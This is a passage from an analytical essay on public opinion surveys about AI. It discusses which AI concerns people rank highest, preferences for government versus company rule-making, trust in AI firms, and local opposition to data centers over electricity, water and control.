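| 7 | Giving up control to AI | 15 | Relationships with AI |
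| 8 | Ideological bias | 16 | Suffering of AI systems |

Concentration of power ranked six places above inequality, but the order in the middle of the table is uncertain because many averages were close together. The definitions also overlapped. Participants read that concentration of power could come from "monopolizing advanced AI systems and their benefits", so some who gave it a high rating may have been thinking about the benefits.

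Superintelligence (AI far more able than people) and low-quality content, which is closer to a complaint about poor performance, ranked near the bottom. People were apparently less worried about AI being too capable or not capable enough than about others using it to deceive or control them. But average concern about both was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

The survey can't show which worries shape people's overall attitude to AI. Travis M. calculates overall concern by averaging the ratings of all 16 worries, so each rating is part of that average and a correlation between the two would be partly circular. Participants also rated their general concern before seeing the list. A regression of that answer on the 16 worries would have been a better test, but he does not report one.

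The two complaints might have been hard to separate even with that regression, because people who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in all 16.

Travis M. found that more conservative participants were less concerned about inequality (a correlation of −0.22), but found no comparable link between conservatism and concern about concentration of power. In a larger poll, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. Conservatives who aren't troubled by unequal gains may still object to a few companies having too much power.

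### Who should write the rules

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the conjoint experiment by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, deals more directly with control. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people from opt-in panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on workplaces, policing and warfare.

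*Governing Artificial Intelligence* randomly varied whether each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would write it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety rather than innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if government authorities rather than technology firms would write it.

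These effects look small partly because both proposals in a pair had the same author about 43% of the time, and such pairs can't reveal a preference between authors. The same was true of their aims. In the remaining 57% of pairs, the shares who chose the government's proposal and the safer one were about:

- government over technology firms: 50 + 1.5 / 0.57 ≈ 53%
- safety over innovation: 50 + 6 / 0.57 ≈ 61%

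The preference for government was therefore slight, and it depended on the order in which people saw the topics. It was about 4 points stronger in the second topic and 3 points stronger in the third than in the first. If the average over all three topics was 3 points, the preference in the first topic was less than 1 point (3 − (0 + 4 + 3) / 3 ≈ 0.7). Many people may have had no view on who should write the rules until they had considered the question several times.

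Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government to technology firms. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private rules where the state is less well equipped to govern complex technology.

Two other results suggest that the wish to control technology firms doesn't come mainly from resentment about who gains. In the workplace, where job losses are an obvious worry, people had no clear preference between governments and firms. Well-paid, highly educated professionals favored government authorship by about 9 points more than people with none of these advantages did. We would expect the opposite if unequal gains were behind the demand for public control. However, the researchers hadn't planned the comparison of professionals, and they didn't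 ask anyone how AI's profits should be shared.

American voters seemed much more decisive in a poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels in June. They preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Democrats were 6 points more likely than Republicans to choose government-led standards (67% and 61%), a much smaller gap than ABC found on inequality.

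The institute asked about one choice at a time, while Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had to weigh who wrote the rules against safety and international reach. A person might prefer government rules when nothing else is at stake but give them up for a safer proposal. The institute also chose which alternatives to offer. For example, it described mandatory standards as preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative was no regulation, which most people would find hard to choose.

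Another reason to treat the institute's figures cautiously is that they show a much larger age gap than Pew's. The institute found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's June survey, which used a random sample, the youngest and oldest adults were only 4 points apart. The gap may differ because of the wording or because the institute surveyed only likely voters, but the young members of its panels may also be unusually keen on technology.

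People can want public control of AI without much trust in politicians. WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which carries ABC's story in full, reports that two-thirds of Americans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, but 49% trusted neither party to handle it. Californians in 1972 chose control by the public, an option missing when the institute and Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between governments and companies.

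### Trust in AI companies and beliefs about AI's abilities

Someone may distrust AI companies because their products make mistakes, or because the products work and the companies will profit from them in ways that harm other people. None of these surveys separates the two reasons. Lundgren and Tallberg measured trust in technology companies but not what people thought AI could do. King's asked workers what AI could do but did not compare their answers with their trust in AI companies.

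A survey that asked the same people about both could use a regression of this form:

support = a + b × capability + c × trust + d × (capability × trust)

Here *capability* is how good someone thinks AI is, *trust* is how far they trust AI companies, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are numbers estimated from the answers. If *d* were positive, believing AI is very capable would raise support more among people who trust the companies than among people who don't. It might even lower support among the most distrustful. This would help to explain why better AI has not made Americans like it more, but we can't tell from the surveys so far whether *d* is positive.

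Across the seven countries, people who trusted technology firms were about as likely as others to agree that AI requires regulation. They also slightly preferred that governments write the rules, though less strongly than people with little trust in the firms.

The King's study has some indirect evidence on capability. It found that 49% of graduate workers thought AI could already do at least some of their work to their own standard, compared with 33% of non-graduates. Graduates were more worried that AI would replace them (45% against 34%), but also more excited that it might make their jobs easier or more interesting (41% against 28%). If graduates are both more worried and more excited because more of them think AI can do their work, then better AI gives people reasons to like it and to fear it. But graduates differ from other workers in many other ways that could also explain these results.

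Low opinions of AI's abilities also don't easily explain Americans' expectations. ABC found that 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, but only 20% saw a big chance that it would make people more productive. Hacking a secure system is difficult, so most people evidently thought AI would become capable of at least some difficult tasks. They may have doubted that it would become reliable enough for everyday work, or taken "productive" to mean something good for workers.

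Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) measured both how much voters expect AI to change their lives and whether they expect the change to be good. The California surveys of the 1970s measured only the first. In February 2026, 70% of 1,741 registered voters expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of that 70%, 43% expected the change to be negative and 25% expected it to be positive, or about 30% and 18% of all respondents.

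### Data centers as a local cost

AI data centers use large amounts of electricity. Nearby residents may face higher bills and more noise whether or not the AI works well, while the benefits may go to users and shareholders far away. Opposition to data centers is therefore a useful example of people reacting to AI's consequences. Perceived capability still matters somewhat, because someone who thinks AI is useless has less reason to put up with the bills and noise.

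ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 Americans from a probability-based panel in October 2026. Fifty-seven percent called AI bad for society, but respondents were evenly split on whether it was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. According to WOND Radio, 66% opposed building new data centers in the United States, and 72% opposed a new one in their own community. Opposition to a local data center was higher among Democrats (81%) than Republicans (58%), and higher in rural areas (78%) than in cities (69%).

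National and local opposition to new data centers differ by only 6 points. If people objected mainly to having a data center nearby, many more of them would accept new ones elsewhere. But people may also oppose distant data centers because they expect higher electricity bills, so opposition everywhere doesn't prove that they object to AI itself.

In an earlier Gallup poll, 48% of Americans strongly opposed having an AI data center in their area, and only 7% strongly favored one (The Washington Times, 2026). Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports that far fewer people opposed a local nuclear power plant. This may be because a power plant supplies electricity while a data center uses it.

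ABC's pollsters did not ask opponents for their reasons, but others asked voters in general about specific concerns. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that in December 2025, 65% were very concerned about data centers' effect on energy prices, 55% about the reliability of the power grid and 51% about local resources such as water and land. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of June 2026, 77% worried that data centers would raise electricity costs, and half feared that someone in their household could lose a job because of AI (Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*). The pollsters chose these concerns, so the results don't show which ones opponents would have named unprompted.

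*Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, and that Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

Some people object to who makes the decisions. Nancy Antunes, a retired woman in Massachusetts, told the reporters that "decisions are being made for the company, not for the community". Lower electricity bills would not fully address her complaint, but a local vote on each data center might.

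Voters' views can change when they hear about different consequences. *Data Centers* (2026), by the Rainey Center, a policy group, reports that net support rose by 31 points when voters learned that modern data centers recycle water. About 16 in 100 voters switching from opposition to support would produce that rise, since each switch changes the net figure by two. The result favors the claim that attitudes follow consequences, because recycling water doesn't make AI more capable. But voters heard only a favorable message, and the effect may not last.

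The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that rules matter as well. When voters had to choose between banning a local data center and allowing it with no rules for its AI, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow it. When allowing it came with rules on safety, security and transparency, and with job protections such as retraining, support for the ban fell to 38% and 47% chose to allow it. The rules did not mention electricity or water, so concern about those can't be the only reason for opposition. But the package combined limits on AI companies with help for workers, so the poll can't show whether voters cared more about who controls AI or who gains from it.

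The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition to data centers has grown even though general opinion of AI has not worsened. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that public opposition has stalled or blocked projects worth more than $100 billion, and that bans on new construction are spreading. Few people signed the petitions about AI in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, but with a planned data center, residents have a specific project to oppose and a local authority to lobby.
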